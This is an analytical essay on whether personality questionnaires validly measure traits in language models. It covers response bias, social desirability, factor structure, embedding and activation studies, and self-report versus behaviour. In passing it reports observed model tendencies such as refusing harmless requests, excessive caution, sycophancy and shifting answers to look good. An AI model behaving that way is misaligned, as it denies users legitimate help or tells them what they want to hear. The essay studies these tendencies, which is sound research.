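Like response bias, desirability creates a shared dimension only if models differ in it. In Salecha and colleagues' comparison of one question with ten, the shifts ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 across the eight models. With that much variation in desirability, two traits will correlate at 0.92 only if all other differences on each trait have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Zierahn's finding that models hardly differ makes this more believable, since small differences in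 desirability are enough to make traits correlate strongly if they otherwise barely vary.

Making a model choose between statements that look equally good can reduce its bias toward desirable answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this with 30 pairs of statements. The statements in each pair measured different traits but were matched on desirability, using ratings by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models answered as 50 personas with known trait levels and were told first to answer honestly, then to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the answers consistently shifted by a large amount between the two instructions. With the matched pairs, the shifts were substantially smaller, and the answers still largely recovered the personas' traits. However, the shift only measures how much a model's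 answers change when it is told to impress, so a model whose "honest" answers already look as good as possible would appear to have no bias.

Researchers can also reword the items to make it less obvious which answer looks better. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, a study of people, changes "Like order" to "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". If four traits still merged across models after such rewording, desirability would be a less likely cause.

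### The general factor of personality

In people too, the Big Five traits consistently correlate with each other, which gives rise to a general factor of personality. This factor seems to capture the socially desirable ends of the scales, and psychologists dispute whether it is a real characteristic or a product of flattering self-descriptions. *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP* (Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel, 2017) argues that it is real, drawing on research on personality disorders and on animals, whose traits aren't measured by self-report.

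In language models, the factor could also come from their training text. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyse three sets of trait words from classic studies and found a general factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. It correlated 0.86 with the general factor in human data published in 1997. A model could therefore learn that desirable traits go together without any tendency to present itself favourably. However, this doesn't explain why models' scores differ, because models that learned the same association could all have the same scores.

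The general factor is much weaker in people than in Zierahn's results. If the Big Five correlate at about 0.25 in people, one component accounts for 40% of the variance in the five scores, compared with the 75% calculated above. The 40% isn't comparable with Plisiecki and colleagues' 47.1%, because at the same average correlation, a first component accounts for a larger share of the variance when there are fewer scores. With 45 scores, an average correlation of 0.25 would give only 27%, and 47.1% would require one of about 0.46.

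### Items that presuppose a human life

Some items have no obvious answer for a language model. For example, one item in the BIS/BAS scales is about whether it is hard to find time for a haircut, and one in a questionnaire on close relationships is about whether it helps to turn to one's romantic partner. One model may answer as a person with hair and a partner would, while another denies having either. If models differ in this choice, their answers to many items on unrelated topics will be correlated across models.

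On items about human life, the effect would look much like response bias, but it should disappear on items that apply to a model. The table shows how a stronger tendency of each kind would change the answers to three invented items.

| Tendency | "I make friends easily" | "I often feel lonely" | "I check my work for mistakes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with everything | Higher | Higher | Higher |
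| Giving the answer that looks good | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Answering as if living a human life | Higher | Higher | Unchanged |

Missing answers suggest that models treat such items differently. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, 7.1% of answers were missing or unusable with the neutral framing, compared with 3.1% when models simulated a human. With the neutral framing, 48 of the 50 models completed the questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs, but only 13 completed one on inner speech and nine one on anxiety. The loadings for inner speech and anxiety therefore come from the few models that answered every item.

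The human ratings might have shown whether these items cause the merging, but the raters hardly agreed on which items depend on a human world. Even their averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.36, which would shrink any true correlation to about 60% of its size. The observed correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that such items don't matter.

Two other results suggest that they aren't the main cause. The LLM-analog framing let models answer items about human experience as themselves, yet the first component still accounted for 41.3% of the variance. Zierahn's best inventory was presumably an adapted one, since only adapted items reached sufficient content validity, but four traits still merged.

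A proper test would give the same models pairs of items that measure the same trait, with the same keying and similar desirability, where only one item in each pair presupposes a human life. If the traits merged on the human items but separated on the others, the human content would be the cause. If they merged equally on both, the cause would be something else, most obviously the models' training. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human, but they note that models from the same developer differ too much for company policy alone to explain the pattern. They propose testing the idea on open models with saved training checkpoints, which would let researchers see when the shared dimension appears.

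## Judging results that reproduce the human structure

Some studies find the human structure in language models. The strongest questionnaire evidence comes from a 2023 preprint by Serapio-García and colleagues, published in revised form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Other researchers have looked for human dimensions in word probabilities and in a model's internal activity, which often match people more closely than questionnaire answers do.

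### Reliable scores from 50 self-descriptions

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Developers have since replaced all of these models. Under each of 1,250 prompts, a model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 75 items on mood, aggression, creativity and values.

Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.95 to 0.98 across the five traits for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model trained to follow instructions, and from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o. These values are less impressive than they look because the IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, and with that many items, an average correlation of 0.24 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

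The convergent evidence, meaning how well two questionnaires agree on the same trait, is better. In both models, the IPIP-NEO and Big Five Inventory scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. Scores for different traits correlated at only 0.39 in Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.42 in GPT-4o, ignoring the sign, so the five scores clearly weren't copies of one score. In Flan-PaLM 540B, every trait also correlated more strongly with the same trait on the other questionnaire than with any other trait.

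The five traits weren't very separate either. If every pair correlates at 0.42, a single component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.42)/5, or 54%, of the variance in the five scores, compared with the 40% estimated earlier for people.

The criterion evidence concerns whether personality scores correlate with the characteristics that go with personality in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. Serapio-García and colleagues accepted a scale if these correlations matched or exceeded the human ones. That is a strange standard for a simulation of people, because a model that makes nearly every conscientious persona ambitious exaggerates a human tendency.

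The researchers also compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They set one trait at a time to one of nine levels by adding adjectives to the self-descriptions. Four models then wrote social media posts as the resulting characters, and separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated 0.67 with the questionnaire scores on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier human research.

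The same adjectives shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers. If the prompted level correlates 0.9 with the questionnaire score and 0.75 with the rating of the posts, the score and the rating will correlate at about 0.68 even if nothing else connects them. Comparing characters with the same prompted level would show whether the questionnaire predicts anything about the posts that the adjectives don't.

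### What the 72 percent means

Serapio-García and colleagues decided against using factor analysis as a test of validity, partly because they were using existing questionnaires and not constructing a new one. But confirmatory factor analysis is meant for exactly this situation, where the structure is already fixed.

They also thought they didn't need to check the factor structure if the scale scores were reliable and had the right correlations. But an average over 60 items can meet both conditions even if many of the items belong to other factors. They relied on McDonald's omega as a partial check, but it evidently isn't enough on its own. PaLM 62B, a model without instruction tuning, had an omega of 1.00 on every trait, although its alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

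Their best reason was that the 1,250 prompts repeat the same personas with small changes in wording, so the rows lack the random individual variation that factor analysis requires. This is correct, but it also weakens their other results, because the p-values for the correlations treat all 1,250 rows as independent.

A later version of the preprint nevertheless includes an exploratory factor analysis, presented "with great caution". Thirteen of the 18 models passed Bartlett's test and had a KMO above 0.50. For each of these, the analysis extracted five factors from the IPIP-NEO answers and applied equamax, an orthogonal rotation, because it gave the most interpretable solution across models. Each factor was named after the trait whose items had the largest total loading on it, counting only absolute loadings above 0.30. An item counted as correct if it loaded at least 0.30 on the factor named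 after its trait. Over 72% of items were correct for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

The analysis can't show that there are five dimensions, because the software would have returned five factors from data with two dimensions or twelve. The correlations also don't favour equamax over any other rotation. Researchers who expect the Big Five will probably find a solution easier to interpret the more it resembles the Big Five, which pushes the percentage up. But the study used the same rotation for all the models, so the gap between 72% and 45% is more trustworthy than either figure.

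Naming the factors afterwards raises the percentage further, and the threshold is lenient. An item that loads 0.32 on all five factors counts as correct, though it belongs to none of them in particular. If every item loaded above the threshold on two of the five factors at random, about 40% would be correct, so the results for the two weakest models may be due to chance. The 72% is harder to explain by chance, since it would take between three and four such loadings per item. The preprint doesn't report a figure for people from the same procedure, which would make the 72% easier to judge.

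Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated the factor scores with the ordinary scale scores. If each factor were the trait it was named after, these correlations should be close to 1.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
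| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

They conclude from the averages, 0.62 to 0.73, that the scale scores adequately reflect the factors. But each of the two best models has a trait that its factors largely fail to capture. Flan-PaLM 540B's neuroticism factor shares only 14% of its variance with the neuroticism score, and GPT-4o's extraversion factor shares only 17% with the extraversion score.

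This is good evidence that large instruction-tuned models can give distinguishable scores on five traits when they imitate different people, but much weaker evidence that the 300 items group as they do in human data.

### Human dimensions in what models know

A model could also contain the human structure without showing it in its questionnaire answers. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the probabilities a model gives to personality adjectives. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into patterns and orders them by how much of the variance each accounts for. The first five patterns corresponded to the Big Five and accounted for 74.3% of the variance.

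The 74.3% measures how well five patterns summarise the table, not how closely they match human data. A table dominated by the contrast between flattering and unflattering adjectives could give the same percentage. Better evidence is that personality assessments using the patterns were up to 21% more accurate than scores a model gave when asked directly.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, computed embeddings of the 57 PVQ-RR items instead of collecting answers to them. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The study correlated the items' lists, treating each position in a list as a respondent.

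Raw embeddings of questionnaire items rarely correlate negatively, because all the items share general features of language. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of the 57 items from each item's embedding. This is mathematically the same as centring each respondent's ratings, so it was bound to produce some negative correlations. But it doesn't determine which pairs of values will correlate negatively, so the pattern is still informative.

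They compared the result with pooled human data from 49 countries. The 171 correlations between values in the embeddings correlated 0.74 with the human ones, or 55% shared variance. After alignment, the two axes of the map had congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human axes. By a rough calculation, these congruences correspond to a misfit of about 0.28 on the scale used earlier for the circle of values. With the plain prompt, all six of Rozen and colleagues' models had a misfit of at least 0.42.

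These figures come from the best of five embedding models, and the questionnaire is online, so the model may have learned about it in training. The result is still important for interpreting the other studies, because the wording of the items and what the model has learned about language were enough to produce the match. Nobody answered the questionnaire, so the match can't come from anyone's values.

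Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They collected 26,334 questions from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. They then took the difference between the average activations for answers that expressed the value and for answers that didn't, and used it as the direction for that value.

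For each of ten values, one study took the component common to the prompted and unprompted directions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variance in the ten common directions, and related values were near each other. The study compared the results with Schwartz's theoretical circle, not human answers, and found an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broad groups of values.

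That $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it sounds because four points are easy to align. If each group is one point, four random points would have an average $R^2$ of 0.5 with the corners of a square. The alignment of all ten values is stronger evidence, and Han and colleagues report that it was significantly better than chance. Some of that alignment may still come from GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini tends to label the same answers as expressing both benevolence and universalism, the two directions will be similar whatever the tested model has learned.

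The most thorough comparison is *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, September 2026). It starts from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits are close in the human data if the characters who score high on one also score high on the other.

Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct responded to everyday scenarios as characters from opposite ends of each scale. The difference between the average activations at the two ends gave a direction for each of 385 traits. Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, similarities in the model correlated at 0.765 with those in the human data. Without pairs of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.708.

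These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the human ratings also influenced the prompts. For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues' prompts named the five characters that people had rated as most extreme. If the same character represents both "cunning" and "ruthless", the two directions will be similar partly for that reason. On the 220 traits also tested with prompts that named only the trait, the correlation was 0.635 without the characters and 0.775 with them. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still far higher than chance would produce.

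However, the structure differed from the Big Five. Two components accounted for 59% of the variance, and Geng and colleagues interpret them as intellectual competence and social warmth, the dimensions psychologists find in people's impressions of others. This makes sense because the human data are also impressions of others. They show which traits people expect to go together, rather than how people differ when they describe themselves.

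### Representing a structure and varying along it

One kind of study readily finds human dimensions, while another finds response bias or one merged dimension. The most plausible explanation is that language reflects which traits go together in people. A model trained on enough text can learn these relations and use them to imitate people, but this doesn't make models themselves differ along the same dimensions. Similarly, a novelist may write fifty characters whose traits combine as they do in real people, but we would learn little from them about how novelists differ from each other.

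The factor equation makes this more precise. Suppose that a model answers as a character with trait levels $t$:

$$x = \mu + \hat\Lambda\, t + u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average answer to each item, and $\hat\Lambda$ contains what the model has learned about how the traits affect the answers. Response bias and noise are both in $u$. If $u$ is unrelated to the traits and $\hat\Lambda$ is the same in every row, then

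$$\text{Cov}(x) = \hat\Lambda\,\text{Cov}(t)\,\hat\Lambda^{\top} + \text{Cov}(u)$$

A model represents the human structure if $\hat\Lambda$ resembles the human loadings. But the structure appears in the answers only if the trait levels $t$ also vary from row to row. If every row has the same trait levels, $\text{Cov}(t)$ is zero and the answers vary only through bias and noise, however closely $\hat\Lambda$ matches the human loadings.

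The embedding and activation studies try to measure something like $\hat\Lambda$ directly, while factor analysis of answers measures the whole right-hand side. The two methods can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is right, the human structure should become clearer as persona prompts reveal more about the traits. Mistral 7B provides a rough test because two groups of researchers gave it very different personas. *Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Iwai and colleagues, 2025) used each of 120 IPIP items as a persona. For example, one prompt told the model that it had the personality of someone who makes friends easily, then asked it to rate the 60 items of the BFI-2.

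In an exploratory factor analysis with five factors, all 12 agreeableness items loaded on one factor and eight of the 12 conscientiousness items on another. Both groups included reverse-keyed items. The factor named extraversion was much weaker, with only three extraversion items, all reverse-keyed. Serapio-García and colleagues instead gave Mistral 7B descriptions of hobbies, families and jobs. Alphas were 0.29 to 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.03 to 0.12 for the base version. The contrast is in the predicted direction, although the questionnaires and methods of reading the answers also differed.

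Zhao and colleagues supplied the variation themselves by using five groups of 24 personas, one group per trait, as Rozen and colleagues did by naming values. Only the connections between personas and items came from Mistral, and those aren't evidence that it has five traits.

The explanation fits other persona results less well. It doesn't predict that the same kind of demographic prompt would give a good map of values for the Gemma models and a poor one for GPT-4. Nor does it fully explain why GPT-4 did badly on the BFI-2 with personas that seem about as informative as the self-descriptions that worked for GPT-4o. GPT-4o probably did better partly because it is a newer model and partly because the study that tested it relied mainly on scores that combine many items, which hide a lot of disorder among the single items.

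For default answers, the prediction is that repeated runs won't show the human structure, even in a model that represents it well. Peereboom and colleagues, Münker, and Rozen and colleagues all got results like this. One of Münker's models was a Qwen 2.5 the same size as the one in which Geng and colleagues found the human structure. But these results are a weak test, because repeated runs with almost no variation would fail to show the structure under any theory.

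Comparisons between models are more informative because models do differ. The explanation predicts that their answers will group according to whatever training changed, and there is no reason to expect those groups to match the Big Five. The response bias in Meyer and colleagues' 56 models and the merged traits in Zierahn's 244 both fit this prediction. But the explanation doesn't predict which dimension should appear instead, so many other results would also have fitted it.

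If the structure comes from language, base models should have it too. But with the same personas that worked for GPT-4o, the base version of Llama 2 70B had alphas between 0.00 and 0.07 on four traits and −0.63 on openness. Perhaps base models have learned the relations but don't apply a persona to a rating scale, or instruction tuning helps create the structure. Extracting trait directions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would help decide between these explanations.

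Some results would count clearly against the explanation. For example, the default answers of a large group of models might still form the Big Five after researchers remove response bias and social desirability, which would mean that models vary along the human dimensions as well as represent them. Or a model might have a humanlike structure in its activations but not show it in its answers, even when given varied and informative personas.

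The second kind of result is currently too easy to explain away by saying that the personas revealed too little. People could make that explanation testable by rating the personas on the five traits before giving them to any model. The ratings would give an estimate of $\text{Cov}(t)$, which people could use to predict the correlations in the answers if the explanation is right.

### Telling recovered structure from supplied structure

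A researcher who finds the Big Five in persona data can test how much of that structure came from the prompts by removing the personas for one trait. With Zhao and colleagues' data, this would mean deleting the 24 conscientiousness personas and factor-analysing the other 96 rows. If the conscientiousness items still formed their own factor, the model must have inferred differences in conscientiousness from personas about other traits. If the factor disappeared, the deleted prompts had supplied the variation behind it.

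Some evidence suggests the factor will weaken. When Serapio-García and colleagues used adjectives to change one trait at a time, scores on the other traits stayed relatively stable. In one 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, median openness stayed near 3 whichever other trait they changed. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more, so the result may depend on which trait the researcher holds out.

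Persona prompts that don't name the construct are a stricter test. Descriptions of what a person did last week are better than trait adjectives or items from another personality questionnaire, because the model has to infer the traits. Researchers should also check how far overlap in meaning between the persona and the items can explain the result. They can predict each answer from the similarity between the embeddings of the persona and the item, then factor-analyse the predicted answers. If the same factors appear, overlap in meaning is enough to produce them.

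The personas also need to be independent, not rewordings of a few descriptions. Descriptions of real people who have completed the same questionnaire are ideal, because the researcher can then compare the model's factor structure with the human one for the same individuals. Factors found in one half of the personas should reappear in the other half, with all rewordings of a persona kept in the same half.

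To judge a figure such as the 72%, the researcher can also shuffle the trait labels of the 300 items many times and repeat the naming and counting after each shuffle. The percentage from the real labels has to be higher than the percentages from the shuffled ones.

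## Deciding what the scores can support

Suppose a company gives its chatbot, model A, the ten agreeableness items from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Model A's mean score is 4.3 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people, and the company announces that model A is more agreeable than people. How much a failed factor analysis matters depends on what the company wants to claim, because only some claims require structural validity.

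| Claim | Needs structural validity? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A averaged 4.3 on these ten items with this prompt | No | A full record of the prompt, settings and answers |
| Model A has an agreeableness of 4.3 | Yes | The ten items group together and apart from the items for other traits |
| Model A is more agreeable than people | Yes | The same grouping in people and models, with equal loadings and intercepts |
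| Model A is more agreeable than model B | Yes | A grouping across models that response bias can't explain |
| Model A will be kinder than model B to angry users | No | A tested correlation between the score and kindness to angry users |

### What each claim needs

The company can always report model A's answers. It should include their spread as well as their mean, because a mean can be unrepresentative of nearly every run, as it was for GPT-3.5's sadism score.

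Calling the score "agreeableness" also assumes that one characteristic of model A underlies all ten answers. Suppose model A averages 4.8 on the six forward-keyed items and 2.4 on the four reverse-keyed ones (3.6 after recoding), while people average 3.9 on both kinds. Model A then looks much more agreeable than people on the forward-keyed items but less agreeable on the reverse-keyed ones, so the company's result depends on the mix of items in the questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues scored each of their 56 models separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The two profiles differed substantially even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, while the average person's two profiles were similar.

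The company could correct for the bias. Half the difference between 4.8 and 2.4 is 1.2, so in the measurement model with a trait and a bias, model A's agreeableness is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 and its bias is 0.6. Its agreeableness is still 0.3 above people's. But the comparison also assumes that a model and a person with the same agreeableness would give the same answers, which would be false if the model had a stronger tendency to give answers that look good. Salecha and colleagues moved GPT-4's scores by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations just by putting 20 questions in a prompt instead of one. If people's standard deviation on the agreeableness scale is 0.5, a shift of that size would be 0.6 points, twice the difference between model A and people.

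Scores can support a ranking of models even without the human factor structure, because models could differ on a dimension that exists only among language models. But that dimension must be the main reason the answers differ between models. Contreras gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 25 models. The extraversion scale had an alpha of only 0.17 across models, while its forward-keyed items alone had an alpha of 0.93. A ranking based on those items would be very consistent, but much of it would probably reflect how readily each model agrees with statements.

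If scores on the ten items correlate with kindness to angry users across many models, the company can use them to predict kindness without knowing why the correlation exists. Even a response bias could be useful, since a model that agrees with every item may also give in to users more often. The company has to test the correlation on the kinds of models and conversations it wants to make predictions about, and it needs many models. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. If a response bias causes the correlation, the correlation may also disappear once developers remove that bias, so the cause is still worth finding.

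Lin makes a similar distinction between uses of language models in psychology. Researchers who use a model as a tool, for example to classify texts, may only have to show that the results are accurate and reliable, but those who describe the model itself in psychological terms need evidence that the terms apply to it.

### Two replies from the company

A low CFI can't by itself rule out a trait in a language model, because people's answers miss the fit cutoffs too, and nobody concludes from this that people have no personality. The case for agreeableness in people rests on other evidence, which is that their answers mostly group by the content of the items and that people who agree with an item usually disagree with its opposite. Language models' answers showed neither pattern in the studies of repeated runs and of whole models, and changing the cutoffs would not fix that.

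If model A is an individual, as the company might also argue, then a failed factor analysis of its repeated runs is weak evidence about whether it is agreeable, because a single individual has no between-person structure to find. The same is true of a single person, but psychologists can interpret one person's score because they have validated the questionnaire on a population that includes people like that person. Model A doesn't belong to that population, so treating it as an individual doesn't let the company place it on a dimension that describes how people differ from each other. Lin argues that language models are neither individuals nor populations in the usual sense, so researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions instead of borrowing them from human research.

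It is still possible to check a single respondent against the human measurement model. In Meyer and colleagues' human data for agreeableness, bias accounts for 15.5% of the variance in trait and bias levels. If people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same share applies to the ten IPIP items, the standard deviation of their bias is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.155}{0.845}} \approx 0.21$$

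Model A's bias of 0.6 is nearly three times as large. Very few people answer like this, which is a good reason not to read model A's score like a person's. Passing this check would show only that a model's answers follow a humanlike pattern, which it could produce by imitating people.

### Three readings of a failed test

Suppose the agreeableness items don't group together in a factor analysis. Language models may have no such trait, or they may have it but the questionnaire may not measure it. The respondents may also have been chosen in a way that leaves no differences in agreeableness to detect, such as by using repeated runs of one model.

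In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defined validity in a way that helps to separate these readings. As Lin summarises it, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. If the trait is absent, no questionnaire can validly measure it. If the questionnaire misses the trait, the trait exists but doesn't affect the answers. If the respondents all have the same level of the trait, the questionnaire may still be valid, but the trait can't produce differences in their scores.

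The same disordered correlations could appear in all three cases, so the company needs other evidence. The table shows what each reading predicts for three further tests.

| Test | Trait absent | Questionnaire misses the trait | Respondents wrongly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same items to respondents whose behaviour differs more | Items still don't group | Items still don't group | Items group |
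| Have people rate the original respondents' behaviour in many situations | No consistent differences | Consistent differences | Hardly any differences |
| Train a model to be more agreeable in some situations, then test it in others | Behaviour changes only in situations like the trained ones | Behaviour changes broadly, but the scores don't | Behaviour and scores both change |

The training in the last test shouldn't use trait adjectives or anything that resembles the questionnaire. Otherwise the model could learn to describe itself as agreeable, and its scores would rise whether or not they normally depend on its behavior. Persona prompts are a poor test for the same reason.

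In the studies of repeated runs, the problem probably lies with the respondents, because the rows of data barely differed. That doesn't explain the results from Meyer and colleagues' 56 models, which are separate systems with different training. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the questionnaires or in the models. Many of the items assume that the respondent has a body or a will, so stable profiles may appear only with questionnaires that suit language models. Models may also lack stable dispositions, since their behaviour depends so much on context, but Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding this too early.

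Lin suggests that structural failures may come from a mismatch between method and model, and cites two studies in which other methods gave more coherent results. One is the study that scored values from free text, but its support for the circle of values depended on a few unusual models. The other, by Lee and colleagues (2025), added detailed scenarios with behavioural choices to a personality questionnaire and found a strong negative correlation between agreeableness and dark traits. The direction is as expected, but a model that always picks the best-looking choice would produce the same correlation. Neither study is strong evidence that the models already had these traits and the earlier methods missed them.

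The hardest conclusion to establish is that language models have no personality. A researcher would need to study respondents that clearly differ, measure their behaviour reliably, and still find no consistency from one situation to another. None of the factor analyses of questionnaire answers meets these conditions, so this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, just as the claim that "model A is more agreeable than people" does.

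### Self-descriptions and behaviour

If a questionnaire misses what a model is like, its scores should disagree with the model's behaviour, and several reports describe such disagreement. Contreras cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found that Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the Big Five Inventory but 5 out of 5 on a scenario about extraverted behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues list *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) among studies in which self-reported traits did not consistently predict behaviour such as social bias, honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or the quality of an interaction.

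According to Lin's review, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' self-reported personalities with the impressions they made on people who had worked through tasks with them. The correlations were weak except for agreeableness, which was consistently related to users' impressions. This exception is somewhat encouraging for the company, but it concerns how users perceive chatbots relative to each other, whereas the claim about model A compares it with people.

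Jiang and colleagues (2024) got better results with personas. The personas' self-reports correlated, to varying degrees, with the traits that human raters perceived in the personas' stories. But the persona prompt shaped both the self-reports and the stories.

Lin also describes a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner. Models that Zakazov and colleagues (2024) prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without a personality prompt. Lin treats this as a reversal of the expected relationship, but it could also be what agreeableness predicts, because the trait covers both kindness and compliance. A compliant person would continue the shocks, while a kind person would refuse to hurt the learner. A researcher therefore has to say in advance which behaviour would count for or against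 the score.

Scores that don't rely on self-description can predict behaviour well. In another study that Lin cites, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured a model's positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, and these scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the model's writing. But both measures concern the tone of words, so they are much more alike than a personality questionnaire and a conversation.

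Most of these comparisons use traits from human psychology, so they can't show why self-reports and behaviour disagree. Models may be unable to describe themselves accurately, or extraversion and the other human traits may be the wrong terms for describing them.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras designed his study to remove this ambiguity. He listed 12 tendencies researchers had already observed in language models, including refusing harmless requests, hedging and agreeing with users too readily. For each, he wrote 20 items with a five-point scale and five scenarios with a choice of four responses. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The items describe observable behaviour and avoid words such as "feel" and "enjoy". In March 2026, 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times each, with a fresh conversation for every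 item.

The factor analysis used only the 240 rating items. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, which Contreras attributes mostly to small effects of the method. He had preregistered parallel analysis as the rule for choosing the number of factors, but instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five because they replicated best and were easiest to interpret. He then kept the 100 items that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others. Selecting items this way makes the scales look cleaner than the original pool, in which five factors explained only 31% of the variance.

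The five factors had a congruence of at least 0.957 between the two halves of the runs, but their confirmatory fit was poor. In a strict model, where each item could load only on its own factor, the CFI was 0.53. It rose to 0.65 when items could load on all five factors, and to 0.81 in a strict model with only the six best items per factor.

High congruence and poor fit may partly have the same cause. Two items that have no factor in common will still correlate by chance across 25 models, typically at about 0.2, positive or negative. Because each model answers so consistently, the same chance correlation appears in every run. This raises the congruence between the two halves and worsens the fit of the confirmatory model.

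To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, such as a casual request for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies per prompt from each model. He had 151 people rate 300 of the 2,500 replies on all five factors. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models. The correlations in the table are across the 25 models.

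| Factor | What high scorers claim about themselves | Alpha | Self-report with human ratings | The same, corrected for unreliability | Human ratings with language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, structuring answers | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeping to the request, withholding judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refusing ambiguous requests, being cautious | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
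| Boldness | Being original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Self-reports correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Human and language-model ratings of behaviour correlated at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that raters could detect.

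Noisy ratings would also lower the correlation with self-reports. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the two reliabilities allow:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{self}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{ratings}}}}$$

For guardedness, the reliabilities are 0.975 and 0.62, so the highest possible correlation is 0.78. Correcting the observed correlation of −0.14 gives −0.14/0.78 = −0.18, so unreliable ratings can't explain the lack of agreement. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

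Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the correlation to about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 is 71% of that limit. But the confidence interval for the observed value runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing by that limit would widen it to between about −0.3 and above 1. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) and was somewhat better at predicting how often the model offered to do more (0.35). Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

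The result for guardedness needs a qualification too, because most of the 20 prompts gave the models little reason to be cautious. On the four prompts that Contreras chose for guardedness, self-reports correlated 0.35 with human ratings, although the interval included zero. It's quite possible that models describe their caution accurately for situations where it matters, and that the other 16 prompts obscured this. A larger set of borderline requests would be a fairer test.

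How a researcher measures behaviour can also change the conclusion. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with language models' ratings of behaviour but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras didn't correct for testing several factors. Still, someone who used only language models as raters would have concluded that the responsiveness scale was valid. The models also seem to judge verbosity mostly by length, since their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, while people's correlated 0.44.

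Even two kinds of self-report, rating items and scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. This makes it doubtful that either format measures the intended tendency, a problem researchers can't detect from alphas above 0.9 and stable factors.

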